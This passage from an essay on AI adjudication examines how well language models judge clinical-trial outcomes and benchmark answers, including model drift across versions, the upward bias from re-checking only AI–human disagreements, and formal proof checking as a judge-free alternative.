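The hybrid found the most events, but the hazard ratios are weak evidence of which method is best, because the two drugs performed almost equally in EUCLID. Errors that fall evenly on both groups can't create a difference between them, so GPT-4 missed nearly a quarter of the events and still produced about the right hazard ratio. DELIVER is a better test because dapagliflozin had a real effect, which errors could hide.

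All these studies applied AI to trials that had already finished, and Vemulapalli and colleagues call for tests in new trials. Aggarwal and Bhatt add that researchers should check whether an AI with access to large amounts of patient data can infer which treatment each patient received. If it can, its errors may favour one treatment group.

Some teams let the AI discard cases that look negative and have people review the rest. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, used this method to find records of conversations about patients' goals of care, and it caught 92.6% of them. People can correct the false alarms but never see the cases the AI discarded, as with an automated monitor that flags AI outputs.

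### When the AI decides alone

The case for replacing people altogether is strongest for simple questions, such as whether a patient reported a hospital stay over the phone. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model called Fu-LLM on 1,046 recorded calls from a heart trial in China. The model read transcripts and answered five questions about each call, including whether the patient had died, gone to hospital or had surgery. Experienced interviewers listened to the recordings and supplied the reference answers.

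On calls from one hospital, Fu-LLM matched the reference 92.3% of the time, while four human staff averaged 83.4%. The staff were trainee radiologists who had each done about 30 follow-up interviews, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than an experienced adjudicator. The model also made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In one case, the speech-recognition software mistranscribed a word as "dead", and the model recorded a death even though the rest of the call showed otherwise.

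The reference answers also covered only what people said on the phone. For two outcomes, the trial's committee had checked medical records as well. Fu-LLM matched the committee on 99.8% of verdicts about whether a patient had died, but on only 53.2% of verdicts about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The experienced interviewers' answers matched 56.4% of the angiography verdicts. The AI had learned to read the calls about as well as the experts did, but the calls were poor evidence of angiography. Callers had asked about "surgery" because patients might not know the word "angiography", and in 31% of calls nobody mentioned surgery at all.

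AI did worse on harder questions. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 decide whether deaths in trials by the drug company Eli Lilly were cardiovascular. GPT-4 matched the experts 68% of the time. Another AI model graded its reasoning 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency but 0.31 for getting the timeline right. A reviewer who judged these explanations by their logical consistency would have trusted many wrong decisions.

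Replacing the model in the middle of a project changes the standard, just as replacing the committee would, even though newer models would probably do better than GPT-4 on the same files. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same calls and instructions on three dates. The last column applies the trial formula to an outcome that 20% of patients actually had.

| Date | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rate GPT-4 would report |
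|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 96.1% | 90.8% | 27% |
| January 2024 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| April 2025 | 91.7% | 97.5% | 20% |

Overall agreement with the reference was 87.5% on the first date and 87.3% on the last, so a developer who tracked only that number would have missed the change. If an AI judge scores one chatbot in January and its successor in April, the new chatbot may appear safer or more dangerous only because the judge has changed.

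This kind of drift is easier to control in software than in people. A team that runs its own copy of a model, as Fu-LLM's developers can, can keep it unchanged for the whole project. A team that rents a model should save a set of old cases and rerun them after every update. The model doesn't retain its earlier answers, so the repeats don't need disguising. If the verdicts have shifted, the team can rerun all the earlier cases on the new version, which would take a human panel months.

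### Marking an AI judge against fallible people

Developers usually check how often an AI judge matches human verdicts before they rely on it. This check is circular if the judge learned from the same kind of verdicts. For example, a model trained on the verdicts of RECORD's original committee would learn the committee's habit of blaming cancer when evidence was missing, and would score well for repeating it.

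If an AI judge is more accurate than the people it learned from, scoring it against their decisions counts its corrections as errors. In *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure* (Cunningham, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a model agreed with a trial committee on 93% of hospital admissions, while the committee's reviewers agreed with each other on 94%. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have been the committee's.

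In physics, checking an AI's answers has exposed errors in experts' solutions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from experts. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved correctly. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

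Older physics tests had many more errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent mistakes by AI models on six benchmarks. Only 19 were actual model errors. The question or reference answer was faulty in 194 cases, and the grading was faulty in 95. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of questions rose from 47% to 79%, although the physicists had also removed 86 of the 202 questions.

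Re-checking the cases where the AI and the human answer differ is reasonable, since at least one of them must be wrong, but re-checking only those cases can raise the AI's score and never lower it. Some answers that counted against the AI will now count for it, and none that counted for it will be re-checked. The score rises even if the re-check favours neither side. In *Extracting Clinical Features From Dictated Ambulatory Consult Notes*, an expert reviewed 138 disagreements between software and human chart reviewers. The expert sided with the software in 71 and the humans in 63, and the software's accuracy still went up.

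Suppose the AI and the human labels are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and 60 of those mistakes are the same.

| | Human label right | Human label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 860 | 40 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 60 |

The AI matches the labels on 920 of 1,000 cases, 860 where both are correct and 60 where both are wrong, so its initial score is 92%. A perfect re-check of the 80 disagreements shows that the AI was right in 40 of them, which raises its score to 96%. This is further from its true accuracy of 90%, because the 60 shared mistakes still count as correct answers.

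Auditing a random sample of the agreements fixes this. Among 200 of the 920 agreed cases, a careful auditor should find about 13 where both were wrong. Scaled up, that is 60, and the corrected score is

$$\frac{920 + 40 - 60}{1000} = 90\%$$

with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The auditor should get the agreements and disagreements in one shuffled queue, without the earlier verdicts. The auditor also needs better evidence than the first adjudicators had, such as the full record instead of a summary, because errors with a common cause will otherwise survive the audit too.

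*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) studied two benchmarks for detecting hallucinations in summaries, meaning claims that the original article doesn't support. Two AI models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every summary, and two of the researchers reviewed only the cases where the models and the human label did not all agree. After the review, Gemini's accuracy on the smaller benchmark, which has 235 summaries, rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

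Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the procedure favoured the models in several ways. The two reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, so their verdicts were no more independent than those of Schroeder's assisted workers. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the label. The models had two of the five votes, so they were certain to win such a vote whenever they agreed with each other. Finally, the researchers assumed the label was correct in all 194 cases where both models matched it. If 5% of those labels were wrong, Gemini's accuracy would fall by about four points, half of its apparent gain.

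Ansari and colleagues used both kinds of audit. On four benchmarks, they checked only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, they checked every question and found faults in 30. GPT-5.6 Sol had received credit for at least one attempt on 36 of the 50, so at least 16 of the faulty questions must have been among those 36, and the narrower audit would have missed them. Even so, the model's score on CMT-Benchmark rose from 61% to 87% after the repairs, so the finding that the old tests underrated it doesn't depend on the narrower audit.

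*TheoPhysEval* also seems to have re-checked only Astra's apparent failures, but the resulting bias is probably small. Its answers are mostly long numbers or sequences of numbers, so two people who make different mistakes will hardly ever reach the same answer, whereas two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match. The remaining risk is that some of the experts used AI to help solve their own problems, so an expert and Astra could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

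A second AI model isn't a good substitute for a human auditor. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the themes Llama chose were closer to GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) than to the unaided workers' (0.44). Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then hide those mistakes.

### Results that need no adjudicator

Mathematical proofs can be checked without a human or AI adjudicator if they are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step against fixed rules. The check needs no reference answer, and its result doesn't depend on how confident or well written the argument is. Chandra and colleagues mention two famous problems that AI agents have solved, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids and the "dying percolation conjecture" about random networks. Both solutions have formal proofs, so a panel of mathematicians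 doesn't have to decide whether the reasoning holds.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. A model could prove a subtly weaker theorem than its developers wanted, and the checker would accept it. But reading one statement carefully is much easier than judging a proof of several hundred pages, and a mistake found there doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The nearest equivalent to formal proof checking in a drug trial is counting deaths from any cause, because nobody has to judge why a patient died.

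Few other outputs can be checked so completely. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested case. Physics problems with a numerical answer need no judge of style, but somebody has to supply the right number, and the software that compares answers can be wrong too. On one benchmark that Ansari and colleagues audited, the grading program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$. *TheoPhysEval* avoided this problem, and the need for an AI judge, by asking for numbers instead of formulas. Two of its questions later turned out to leave a convention open, so it had to accept more than one answer for them.
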